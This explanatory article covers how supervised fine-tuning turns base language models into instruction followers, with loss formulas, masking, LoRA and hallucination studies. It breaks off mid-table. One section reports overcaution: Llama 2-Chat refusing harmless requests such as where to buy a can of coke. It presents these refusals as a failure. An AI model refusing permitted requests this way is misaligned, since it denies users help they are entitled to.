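# Supervised fine-tuning: how it makes language models follow instructions, and how safety alignment builds on it

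## From predicting text to answering requests

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage in training large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The developer collects prompts, pairs each with the answer the model should give, and trains the model to reproduce those answers. This turns a model that continues whatever text it receives into one that generally does what a user asks. Most training against harmful answers starts from the fine-tuned model. Meta described the whole process in unusual detail when it released its Llama 2 models in July 2023, and other researchers have since used those models in their own safety work.

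### Tokens, prediction and pretraining

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a whole word, part of a word, or a single character. An algorithm chooses the tokens in advance based on how often they occur, and the resulting list is the model's vocabulary. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the usual size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, but Llama 2's vocabulary has only 32,000. A rare word without its own token is split into several.

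Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary: how likely that token is to come next. After "The study found that", to take Barolo's illustration, a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", and smaller and smaller shares to thousands of others. To produce text, the software around the model picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a maximum length. So the model never handles a text as a whole. It supplies the factors of a product,

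p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where x₁ to xₙ are the tokens and each factor is the probability of one token given all those before it. Everything a chatbot writes comes out of this loop. An answer, in particular, is just a continuation of a text that happens to begin with a request.

The model learns these probabilities during pretraining. The developer runs it over a huge body of existing text and, at each position, checks how much probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty, or loss, is minus the logarithm of that probability. If the next word in the example was "participants", the loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.5; had the model given the word 50%, the loss would be about 0.7. An optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss slightly, and repeats this over the whole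 corpus. The method scales so far because the text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports pretraining on 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text. Web pages usually make up most of such a corpus, with computer code, books, academic papers and encyclopedias added.

A model with only this training is called a base model. It learns more than grammar. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) point out that a model trained on text from a web forum might learn the question-and-answer format without being assigned it as a task. A trivia site provides even more direct training, because it lists questions with their answers. Sanh and colleagues suspected that such text accounts for much of base models' ability to do tasks they weren't deliberately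 trained for.

### Why a base model may not answer

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, printed a good example. Their prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3, at the time OpenAI's largest base model, wrote no story. It produced three more requests for stories: one about a child who ends up inside a tale of the gods, one about a young man's adventure in a distant age, one about a schoolchild whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible. (The team chose the prompt because it brings out the behaviour, but did not pick among the outputs.)

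This is a sensible prediction. A bare line such as "Write a short story about a frog" could easily come from a list of writing exercises, where the next line is another exercise. On some pages a story does follow, so the model gives that continuation some probability too. But pretraining gives no special weight to what the writer of the line wanted. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios (*An AI to follow instructions*, 2022) that GPT-3 tries to guess a pattern as if the request were "text on a random webpage".

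Users can work around this by writing the prompt so that the answer they want is also the most likely continuation. One way, called few-shot prompting, is to put a few example requests and their answers before the real request. People who worked with base models relied on it heavily, but it takes some skill, and users have to do work that fine-tuning can do once for everybody.

### The order of training

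Developers usually train an assistant in three stages. Pretraining comes first and yields the base model.

Supervised fine-tuning then continues the training on demonstrations, each pairing a prompt with the answer the model should learn to give. The model still predicts the next token, but now in texts where an answer follows a request. When the demonstrations cover a broad range of tasks so that the model learns to follow new instructions, the process is usually called instruction tuning.

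The last stage is preference training, which uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose which of several answers they prefer, a separate reward model learns to score answers according to those preferences, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in May 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

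Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that SFT uses demonstrations to push the model, token by token, towards one particular answer, while RLHF uses comparisons to judge a whole answer and also show the model what to avoid.

Llama 2 went through the stages in this order. Meta released the pretrained model as Llama 2 and the version trained further with SFT and RLHF as Llama 2-Chat, a chat model (one tuned to answer in conversation). Training recipes have since grown longer. Lambert describes a further kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, as in mathematics and coding, and some developers now train several specialist models and merge their skills into one. The order of the stages also varies more. For its R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek returned to SFT after a long run of reinforcement learning, then did more reinforcement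 learning. SFT on requests and answers is still an early step in all of these recipes.

### Ability, instruction following and refusal

A model may be able to do a task but not do it when asked, or it may do tasks when asked but not refuse the ones it should. Discussions of this training often conflate ability, instruction following and appropriate refusal.

A language model can be able to do a task without reliably doing it when asked. Ouyang and colleagues showed GPT-3 a short piece of Python code and asked what one of the lists in it was for. The output printed in their paper is a set of four multiple-choice options, but on repeated tries GPT-3 answered the question about half the time. It could do the task, but it lacked instruction following, which is the disposition to do what the prompt asks, including for kinds of request that were not in the training data. OpenAI made the same distinction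 in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), its announcement of InstructGPT, the fine-tuned version of GPT-3. It wrote that one way to think of the training is that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. How much fine-tuning adds beyond that is a disputed empirical question.

A model that follows instructions will, other things being equal, follow harmful ones. Touvron and colleagues asked an early and a later version of Llama 2-Chat to write a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars. The early version wrote a serviceable one about a robbed traveller who needs money to get home. The later version declined and explained that such emails are unethical and potentially illegal. Several rounds of training separate the two versions, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference. But the early version was clearly able to do the task and did as it was told. OpenAI had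 pointed out the year before that training a model to follow instructions may make it easier to misuse, and that fixing this requires the model to refuse some instructions.

Safety tuning supplies this third property. It teaches a model to decline harmful requests or to answer them safely, for example by explaining the risks. A model trained to follow instructions but not to decline harmful ones is called a helpful-only model. Safety alignment is the finished model's disposition to avoid harmful answers while still helping with legitimate requests. False refusal, in which a model declines a legitimate request, is therefore also a failure of safety alignment.

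### What counts as a refusal

A refusal is an answer that declines to do what the user asked. Refusals tend to begin with some form of "I cannot", which can mean either that the model is unable to comply or that it should not. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorts refusals by this difference. In the "cannot" group, the model lacks the skill or the means (it has no way to handle images, for example), or the request makes no sense. In the "should not" group, there is a reason not to comply, such as that doing so would be illegal. Safety research is about the "should not" group. In these refusals "cannot" means "will not", as Röttger, Kirk and colleagues put it in *XSTest* (2023), a set of test prompts for catching needless refusals.

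A refusal of the "should not" kind is therefore little evidence of whether the model is able to do the task. The wording will be much the same whether the model knows very well how to do it or does not know at all.

It is also not always obvious whether an answer is a refusal. Röttger and colleagues sorted answers by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, because models refuse in so many different ways. An answer that only proposes an alternative (decorate the piñata instead of smashing it) counts as a full refusal. One that warns against "killing time" at the airport and then lists ways to pass the time there counts as a partial refusal. Another team could reasonably classify these answers differently, so refusal rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same criteria.

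A false refusal is a refusal of a harmless request. When asked where to buy a can of coke, the largest Llama 2-Chat model replied that the request was harmful and illegal and that it could not help anyone obtain drugs. Röttger and colleagues call this exaggerated safety and suspect that the models react to certain words more than to the meaning of the sentence. Touvron and colleagues at Meta had also seen it, with prompts such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", which is a sweet. They count a refusal as false only if it rests on a misplaced safety concern, so they exclude answers in which a model states a limit on its ability, such as being unable to join a video call.

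Developers can't simply make a model refuse more, because one that refused every request would be harmless but useless. A model that complied with everything, however, would get full marks on a test made only of harmless prompts, so Röttger and colleagues also wrote harmful counterparts to their harmless prompts, changing as few words as possible. For example, killing a Python process (stopping a running program) becomes killing a person. A safety-aligned model has to help with the first and decline the second. Developers decide where to draw the line in less obvious cases, and even the harmful prompts in the set are only ones that models should refuse "for most applications".

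### How the method came about

The first instruction-tuned models learned from datasets that researchers had built for other purposes. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (September 2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues rewrote examples from 62 of these datasets, covering tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, as plain requests ("Please translate this sentence to French"). They named the method instruction tuning and the resulting Google model FLAN. A month later Sanh and colleagues presented T0, which used the same idea with request wordings from 36 volunteers. OpenAI announced InstructGPT on 27 January 2022. Hired contractors wrote its demonstrations, answering prompts submitted by customers or made up by the contractors, and RLHF followed the SFT. ChatGPT, released late the same year, used nearly the same procedure. In *Alpaca* (13 March 2023), Taori, Gulrajani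 and colleagues at Stanford fine-tuned the smallest of Meta's original LLaMA models on 52,000 demonstrations generated by an OpenAI model. The work cost less than $600 in total, and they warned that they had not designed adequate safety measures for the model. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat together, giving outside researchers both a base model and a safety-tuned chat model made from it.

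## How supervised fine-tuning works, step by step

SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but differs in the texts it trains on and in which parts of them count towards the loss. For example, a short demonstration might consist of the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and the answer "Canberra".

### From a demonstration to a string of tokens

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, so the training software first joins the prompt and answer into one text using a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows who is speaking. In a common format that Lambert describes, each message starts with a special token, followed by the speaker's role and the message itself, and ends with another special token. The role is usually "user" or "assistant", for the two sides of the conversation, or "system", for the developer's standing information and instructions,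 such as today's date or, in Lambert's example, an order to talk like a pirate.

In this format, the demonstration becomes a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a closing marker, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the word "Canberra", and another closing marker. When someone later uses the chat model, the software puts their message in the same format, stopping after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

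A base model typically knows only a few special tokens, such as those for the beginning and end of a text. It has to learn from the demonstrations that an answer follows the assistant marker. The markers themselves are arbitrary, and developers use many different templates, but a model works best with the one it saw in training. (The template can also affect how much safety behaviour survives later fine-tuning.)

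### The loss

Suppose the tokenizer splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra". The answer then has three tokens, because the closing marker counts as one. The loss for the answer is the sum of the three tokens' losses,

L = − Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁),

where x is the prompt, including the template's markers, and y₁ to yₙ are the answer tokens. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, write the standard loss in this form. Here it is with invented probabilities for a model before and after fine-tuning:

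| Answer token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Can" | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| "berra" | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| end marker | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| whole answer | 0.005 | 5.30 | 0.432 | 0.84 |

The first token starts out unlikely because a bare quiz question could easily be followed by another. Even after "Can", the base model gives some probability to continuations like "Can you name the largest city?". The bottom row multiplies the probabilities and adds the losses, so the total loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole answer. That probability rises from 0.5% to 43%.

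The 0.5 for "berra" is its probability given that "Can" came before it, although this model would rarely have chosen "Can" itself. During training, the earlier tokens always come from the demonstration, so the software can compute all three predictions in one pass. When someone uses the model, it continues from what it has already written, including any mistakes.

Training code usually divides the sum by the number of answer tokens. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) does this over a whole dataset. This gives each answer token equal weight, so a 300-token answer counts a hundred times as much as the three-token answer "Canberra".

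### The gradient and the update

The model's last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's score is p − 1 for the correct token and p for every other token, where p is that token's probability. At the first position of the example, "Can" has a probability of 0.05, so its derivative is −0.95. A step against the gradient raises the score of "Can" and lowers all the others, with the largest decreases for the most probable of them. Once "Can" reaches a probability of 0.6, its derivative is −0.4, so the updates get smaller as the model learns.

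Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the last layer back to the first and yields a derivative for every parameter in the network. The optimiser then changes the parameters θ by

θ ← θ − η ∇L,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. (Optimisers in common use, such as Adam, also rescale each step using running averages of past gradients.) A single update changes the probabilities very little. The improvement in the table would take many updates, most of them on other demonstrations. They help with this one because all prompts share the same parameters: a change that makes an answer likelier after one question tends to make answers likelier after other questions too.

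Each update averages over a batch of demonstrations. For OLMo 2, a family of open models, Lambert gives a batch of 256 prompts and a peak learning rate of 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 in pretraining. SFT learning rates are typically ten to a hundred times lower than pretraining rates because the dataset is small, the model is already good, and large steps could damage what it has learned.

### Learning to stop

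The end marker accounts for 1.61 of the initial loss of 5.30 because the model gives it a probability of only 0.2. At that probability, the model would keep writing after "Canberra" four times out of five. After training, it would do so one time in ten.

Without the end-of-turn marker, a base model keeps generating text until it reaches the length limit, so it can follow a correct answer with irrelevant text. In Lambert's example, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. In a chat, a model that runs past the end of its turn may also write the user's next message and reply to it.

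In an exercise from Lambert's book, the reader fine-tunes a small OLMo 2 base model and prints its answers every 50 updates. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred updates, it answers concisely, then stops.

The end marker has to count towards the loss for the model to learn when to stop. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which only the answer and one end-of-text marker contribute to the loss. When the answer is a single label, that leaves about two tokens per example to learn from.

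### Leaving the prompt out of the loss

The formula has no terms for the prompt tokens, which practitioners call masking. The model still reads the prompt and uses it to predict the answer, but the training does not reward it for predicting what the user wrote. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that developers mask prompts because loss on them wastes gradient signal and can lead the model to memorise them instead of learning to respond to them. In conversations with several turns, developers mask all the user's messages. Some train on every assistant message and others only on the last.

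These reasons are plausible, but the experiments don't clearly favour masking. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on seven datasets, with and without loss on the prompts, leaving the template's markers out of the loss in both cases. Including the prompts raised the average score on 18 standard language tasks for all seven datasets. The effect on open-ended answers, measured by how often a GPT-4 judge preferred them to an older OpenAI model's answers, varied much more. Including the prompts raised this share from 4.4% to 9.8% for a dataset with long prompts and short answers. For LIMA, a set of about 1,000 demonstrations with long answers, the share went from 33.1% to 32.9%.

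Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit to less overfitting, meaning that the model memorises less of its training set. Their models trained with prompt loss had a higher loss on the training data but a lower one on new data. The average scores on the standard tasks fit this explanation. The base model scored 49.3, and ordinary masked training on each dataset lowered this to between 45.3 and 48.8. On these tasks, prompt loss mostly made that drop smaller.

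A developer can also give prompt tokens a partial weight. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that with short training answers, weights between 0.01 and 0.5 worked best for multiple-choice and short-answer tests, while weights near 1 worked best for long answers. Chatterjee and colleagues ran the largest comparison, training 525 models from five base models, three datasets and 35 combinations of prompt and answer weights. Across the 15 pairs of base model and dataset, standard masking never had the best average score, and full weight on both prompt and answer had it only once. The best combination beat standard masking by 6.55% on average.

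I̶t is easy to read too much into this.

If all 35 combinations were equally good and differed only by noise, any particular one would still have about a 65% chance of winning none of the 15 pairs. The 6.55% also comes from comparing standard masking with whichever weights scored best on the same tests. But noise probably doesn't explain everything, because six of the 15 pairs gained more than 10%. In a smaller comparison in *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), masking also lowered the average score slightly, from 39.4 to 38.7. Masking is a reasonable default when answers are long, but some loss on the prompt is worth trying when answers are short or there is little data.

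### Where the demonstrations come from

The model learns mainly from the answers, so it matters who or what wrote them. The earliest approach, used for FLAN and T0, was to rewrite existing research datasets as instructions. This produces a huge number of examples cheaply, with answers that people have usually already checked. Flan V2, a later collection of this kind, has over a million examples. But researchers built these datasets for tasks whose answers are easy to score, such as a label or a short phrase, so a model trained on them learns to answer briefly. The dataset on which Llama 2 7B won only 4.4% of comparisons contained 13,533 examples from Flan V2 and a human-written set called Dolly. LIMA, which has long answers, reached 33%. GPT-4, the judge, may favour longer answers, which would exaggerate the gap, but users who ask for advice rarely want a one-word reply.

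Human writers can answer the requests that people actually make, in the tone the developer wants, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. Good answers are slow and expensive to write, so these datasets tend to be small. Dolly has about 15,000 examples. LIMA needed less new writing because it took most of its examples from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow. Human writers also know things that the model does not, which causes another problem.

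The third option is to have a language model write the demonstrations. Self-Instruct, a method published in 2022, starts from a small set of tasks written by people. A model writes new tasks in the same style and answers them. A filter removes near-duplicates and unusable examples, and the same model is then trained on the rest. Alpaca used the same idea to train a small model on the output of a stronger one, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Lambert writes that datasets of around 10,000 examples written by people gave the best results soon after ChatGPT's release, but that large synthetic datasets now work best on most tasks.

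Answers generated by a model carry over its faults. The Alpaca dataset contained enough bad examples that a cleaned version now circulates, which Chatterjee and colleagues used. A smaller model may also learn a stronger model's style without gaining its knowledge. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study by Gudibande and colleagues that found this in models trained to imitate proprietary chatbots.

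### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. This takes a lot of memory, because the optimiser has to store a gradient and running averages for each parameter as well as the parameter itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the fine-tuned model uses

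W = W₀ + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number that the developer chooses. (Implementations also multiply BA by a constant.) B starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly like the base model.

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries, and full fine-tuning trains all of them. With r = 8, LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Each variant's saved additions took up 35 megabytes, so a company could store a hundred variants of the model in little more space than one. After training, the company can add BA to W₀ once and run the result at the same speed as the original model.

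A low-rank addition can store only a limited amount of information. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from Thinking Machines, a company that sells fine-tuning, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA reached the same loss on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, but fell behind when the data exceeded the capacity of the added matrices. It also needed a learning rate about ten times higher, and it did worse when applied only to the attention layers, as Hu and colleagues had done. Each LoRA training pass took about two-thirds as much computation as one of full fine-tuning.

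Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures, even when the loss is equal. The loss also does not measure whether the model's answers are true.

### What imitation copies

The SFT loss does not depend on whether an answer is good. If a demonstration gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, training would raise the probability of "Sydney" just as it would for a correct answer. The model is also trained to imitate any padding, bad arguments and misplaced confidence in the demonstrations. Filtering the data can remove visibly bad answers, but a correct answer can also do harm if it contains facts the model doesn't know. The model may then learn to make specific-sounding claims whether or not it has the knowledge to support them. Researchers call the resulting false statements hallucinations.

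In 2024, Ghosh and colleagues studied these problems by fine-tuning several base models, chiefly Llama 2, on five instruction datasets of 1,000 to 326,000 examples, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. GPT-4 rated the models' answers to 800 test instructions, and human experts examined some of the answers in detail. A LoRA model trained on 1,000 examples scored higher for factuality and helpfulness than a fully fine-tuned one trained on 326,000. The team concluded that instruction tuning adds no knowledge, and that full fine-tuning damages the knowledge a model already has.

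One fully fine-tuned model, asked for the longest and shortest words in English, answered "Hooptown U.S.A." and "atom". The experts traced these answers to training examples about a basketball tournament and about the smallest atom. They found sources of this kind for 87% of 1,000 hallucinated phrases from fully fine-tuned models, but for only 13.9% of 500 from LoRA models. These percentages don't measure how often either kind of model hallucinates. Tracing a phrase to its source also requires judgement, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult.

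To test the effect of long answers, four experts compared a model trained on the original LIMA answers with one trained on versions that GPT-4 had shortened. In 32.5% of cases, only the first model invented facts to lengthen its answer. In another 18%, only the first model got the core facts wrong. The longer answer was accurate and preferable in 11.5% of cases.

Later work supports the general worry but corrects the part about LoRA. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, sorted factual questions by whether a base model could already answer them. They then trained the model on 8,000 questions it reliably got right and 8,000 it never did, and tested it on other questions it had known beforehand. Accuracy on these rose to 93% while the model was learning the question-and-answer format, then fell by about 15 points as it memorised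 the new facts. This fall did not occur when they trained only on known facts, so the new facts caused it rather than fine-tuning as such.

LoRA gave little protection in this experiment, with final accuracy close to that of full fine-tuning across the ranks Kaplan and colleagues tried. The LoRA models of 2024 may have kept their knowledge mostly because they learned less from the data. Ghosh and colleagues used the same learning rate for both methods, but Thinking Machines later estimated that LoRA needs about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning. Two other measures worked much better for Kaplan and colleagues. Training only the attention layers let the model learn the format while learning almost none of the new facts. Self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of itself, let it learn the facts and cut the fall in accuracy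 to about 2 points.

The damage was smaller with ordinary instruction data. After standard SFT on 15,000 Alpaca examples, factual accuracy was 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below the base model's.

Kaplan and colleagues also studied why learning new facts makes models forget old ones. They trained models on invented facts about entities with either realistic names or random strings of characters as names. The facts about realistic names caused forgetting that grew with the number of facts, while even a million facts about random strings caused almost none. This suggests new facts interfere with similar old ones. If the model had learned to guess or had run out of capacity, the random strings should have caused forgetting too.

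This explains errors about things the model used to know. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering whether SFT also teaches a model to make claims about things it never knew. The researchers split the answers in 3,468 human-written demonstrations into individual claims. For each factual claim, they asked the base model, Qwen3 4B, five questions to test whether it could recall the fact consistently. It could for 79% of the factual claims. Another model then rewrote the answers without the other 21%, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little remained.

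They tested the fine-tuned models by asking for biographies of 500 people. Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the checkable claims from the model trained on the original demonstrations, and 56.2% from the model trained on the rewritten ones. Most of the improvement came from saying less. The second model declined to answer for 252 people instead of 4, a "cannot" refusal based on lack of knowledge, and the number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. Becker and colleagues found that almost all the refusals were about people on whom the ordinary model had hallucinated, though on a second test the model also refused some questions about well-known subjects.

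A milder filter, which removes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability, avoided most of this drawback. It raised the supported share to 45.1%, with almost as many supported claims as before (5,043) and only 3 refusals. By these figures, the number of unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 6,100. This is good evidence that training a model on demonstrations beyond its knowledge encourages it to make things up, and that developers can reduce the problem without making the model much less informative. The problem remains large, since more than half of the checkable claims in those biographies were unsupported.

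## How much of instruction following the fine-tuning adds

In early results, instruction tuning seemed to give models a new ability. Wei and colleagues sorted FLAN's 62 datasets into clusters of similar tasks, then tested each kind of task on a version of the model fine-tuned only on other clusters. The version tested on translation, for example, was fine-tuned without translation demonstrations. With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

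Instruction tuning may mostly have helped FLAN recognise which task was requested, rather than taught it how to do the task. Other results from the same study fit this more modest explanation. Versions with 8 billion parameters or fewer got worse at unseen tasks after instruction tuning. Tuning also helped little with tasks that already amount to continuing a text, such as completing a sentence, where a base model needs no instructions.

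### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, turned this idea into a general claim, which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that what a model knows and can do comes "almost entirely" from pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which of the many formats it has seen to use when answering people. ("Alignment" here means turning a base model into an assistant, not safety in particular.)

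If this is right, a small number of demonstrations should be enough. Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 of them: 400 from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, 50 from a research dataset, and 200 they wrote themselves. They wanted varied requests but answers in a uniform style. For example, they took only Stack Exchange answers that were highly rated, 1,200 to 4,096 characters long, and not written in the first person. They then fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on this set, with no preference training.

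Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58%, and DaVinci003's in 65%. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 demonstrations. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and found 25 excellent, 19 acceptable, and 6 that did not meet the prompt's requirements.

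More data of the same kind did not help. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, Zhou and colleagues increased the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold, but the average helpfulness score ChatGPT gave the answers stayed flat. Filtering the examples for quality raised the score by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding a few conversations with several turns also made a large difference. LIMA was first trained without any, and it failed in 15 of 42 turns in a test of ten conversations. After the team added 30 and trained the model again, it failed in 1 of 46 turns.

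LIMA did less well on safety. Its training set included 13 full or partial refusals, and it responded safely to 24 of the 30 sensitive prompts tested, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

This is good evidence that 1,000 demonstrations can turn a strong base model into a usable assistant, but weaker evidence about where the model's abilities come from. The raters compared answers to open-ended requests, where clear, well-organised answers tend to be rated highly, and they may have missed some errors. Ties also count in LIMA's favour in all the percentages above, and raters still preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time.

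### Replacing fine-tuning with a prompt

If fine-tuning only selects a style, a prompt might select it too, without changing any weights. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first checked how often a chat model and its base model disagree. They collected Llama 2-Chat 7B's answers to 1,000 prompts. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of positions and in its top three in 92.2%.

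The largest differences were mostly in words that set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and in words used to refuse, such as "cannot". The differences were also more common near the beginning of an answer. Words that carried the facts usually ranked first in both models.

These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model always continues text that the chat model wrote, which makes the next token easier to predict, as "Can" did for "berra" in the earlier example. Even at 77.7% agreement, the two models would choose differently about 45 times in a 200-token answer. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) make a similar point with chess in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. A weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which of the other 5% to change, and how, could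 be very hard.

The better test is whether a prompt works in practice. Lin and colleagues wrote one called URIAL, which is 1,011 tokens long. It describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and gives three example requests with answers. The answers imitate ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where suitable, and a short summary. The same prompt goes in front of every request. OpenAI models then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. The averages were:

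| Base model | Simple template, no examples | URIAL prompt | Fine-tuned version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The fine-tuned versions are Llama 2-Chat, which also had RLHF, and Mistral 7B Instruct, which had only SFT. With the prompt, the weakest base model closed most of the gap to its fine-tuned version, and the other two slightly outperformed theirs. A different set of three examples worked just as well with Mistral.

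The style of the examples mattered a lot. With plainly written examples, Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.18. Lin and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis, but it could also mean that the judges favor ChatGPT's style. Factuality scores rose from 3.14 with the simple template to 4.16 with URIAL, though the three examples could hardly have supplied the facts for hundreds of unrelated questions. Either the prompt helped the model use facts it had already learned, or GPT-4 overrated the accuracy of confident, well-structured answers. Human raters agreed with the automatic judgments in 87.8% of the pairwise comparisons, but people can make the same mistake.

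URIAL was weak at coding and mathematics, as were the open chat models in the comparison, and Lin and colleagues write that such tasks may still need fine-tuning. Prompting had done less well with an older base model, GPT-3. OpenAI's raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's even when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt.

### Training on answers without the requests

Two teams independently removed the requests from instruction tuning. This method, called response tuning, leaves the prompt empty, so each training example contains only the marker that opens the assistant's turn, followed by an answer. The model learns what answers look like, but the training doesn't connect them to requests.

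*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) tested response tuning, which trains a model on answers without the requests, using four base models and three datasets. Three students rated the models' answers to 805 requests. They judged 5% of the base Llama 3.1 8B's answers excellent. After response tuning on a cleaned version of Alpaca, they judged 91% excellent, compared with 97% after ordinary instruction tuning on the same data. The gap between the two methods was wider with LIMA (82% against 91%) and Dolly (79% against 91%).

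Including the requests in training does help, most visibly when a prompt has several detailed requirements. On a test that counts how many such requirements an answer meets, the response-tuned Llama model met 69% and the instruction-tuned one 77%. One prompt required five exam questions, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model wrote suitable questions but put the keywords first and separated them with commas.

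An and colleagues also removed the requests from a version of the URIAL prompt, leaving only sample answers. The scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B barely changed. In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 passages from news articles, which GPT-4o had edited for readability and tone. The resulting model could answer a wide range of requests in the concise style of the passages.

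Hewitt and colleagues ran a similar experiment on two base models, Llama 2 7B and an early OLMo model, using LIMA's answers. They measured how often an automatic judge preferred a response-tuned model's answer to an instruction-tuned one's, correcting for length. Equally good models would each score 50%. The response-tuned models won about 43% of the time, and the base models less than 5%.

Hewitt and colleagues also tested a possible explanation. They took pairs of requests and checked whether a model gave the right answer to a request a higher probability than it gave the answer to the other request:

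p(answer | request) > p(other answer | request).

This held 80.4% of the time for the base Llama 2 7B and 77.4% after instruction tuning, so the base model could already match answers to requests about as well as the tuned one. The base model usually doesn't answer requests, because it gives other continuations, such as another request, a higher probability than any proper answer. Response tuning makes answers in general more likely, and the model's existing preferences then favour the right one.

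Hewitt and colleagues checked several less interesting explanations. One was that answers repeat part of the question, which would give the model some information about the missing request. Fewer than 10% of LIMA's answers begin this way, and removing the repetition hardly changed OLMo's result. The words "user" and "assistant" in the template also mattered little. With the meaningless labels A and B instead, the response-tuned Llama model still won 41.8%. A harder problem is that developers now often include instruction data in pretraining. Llama 2's pretraining data is not public, so the team also used OLMo, whose developers did not deliberately include instruction data.

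### Training on one unrelated task

Response tuning still shows the model the kind of answer it should give to ordinary requests, so Hewitt and colleagues also trained models on a single narrow task, such as writing poems from their titles. They then gave these models ordinary requests and compared the answers with those of the instruction-tuned model, as before.

| Training | Examples | Llama 2 7B win rate | OLMo 7B win rate |
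| --- | --- | --- | --- |
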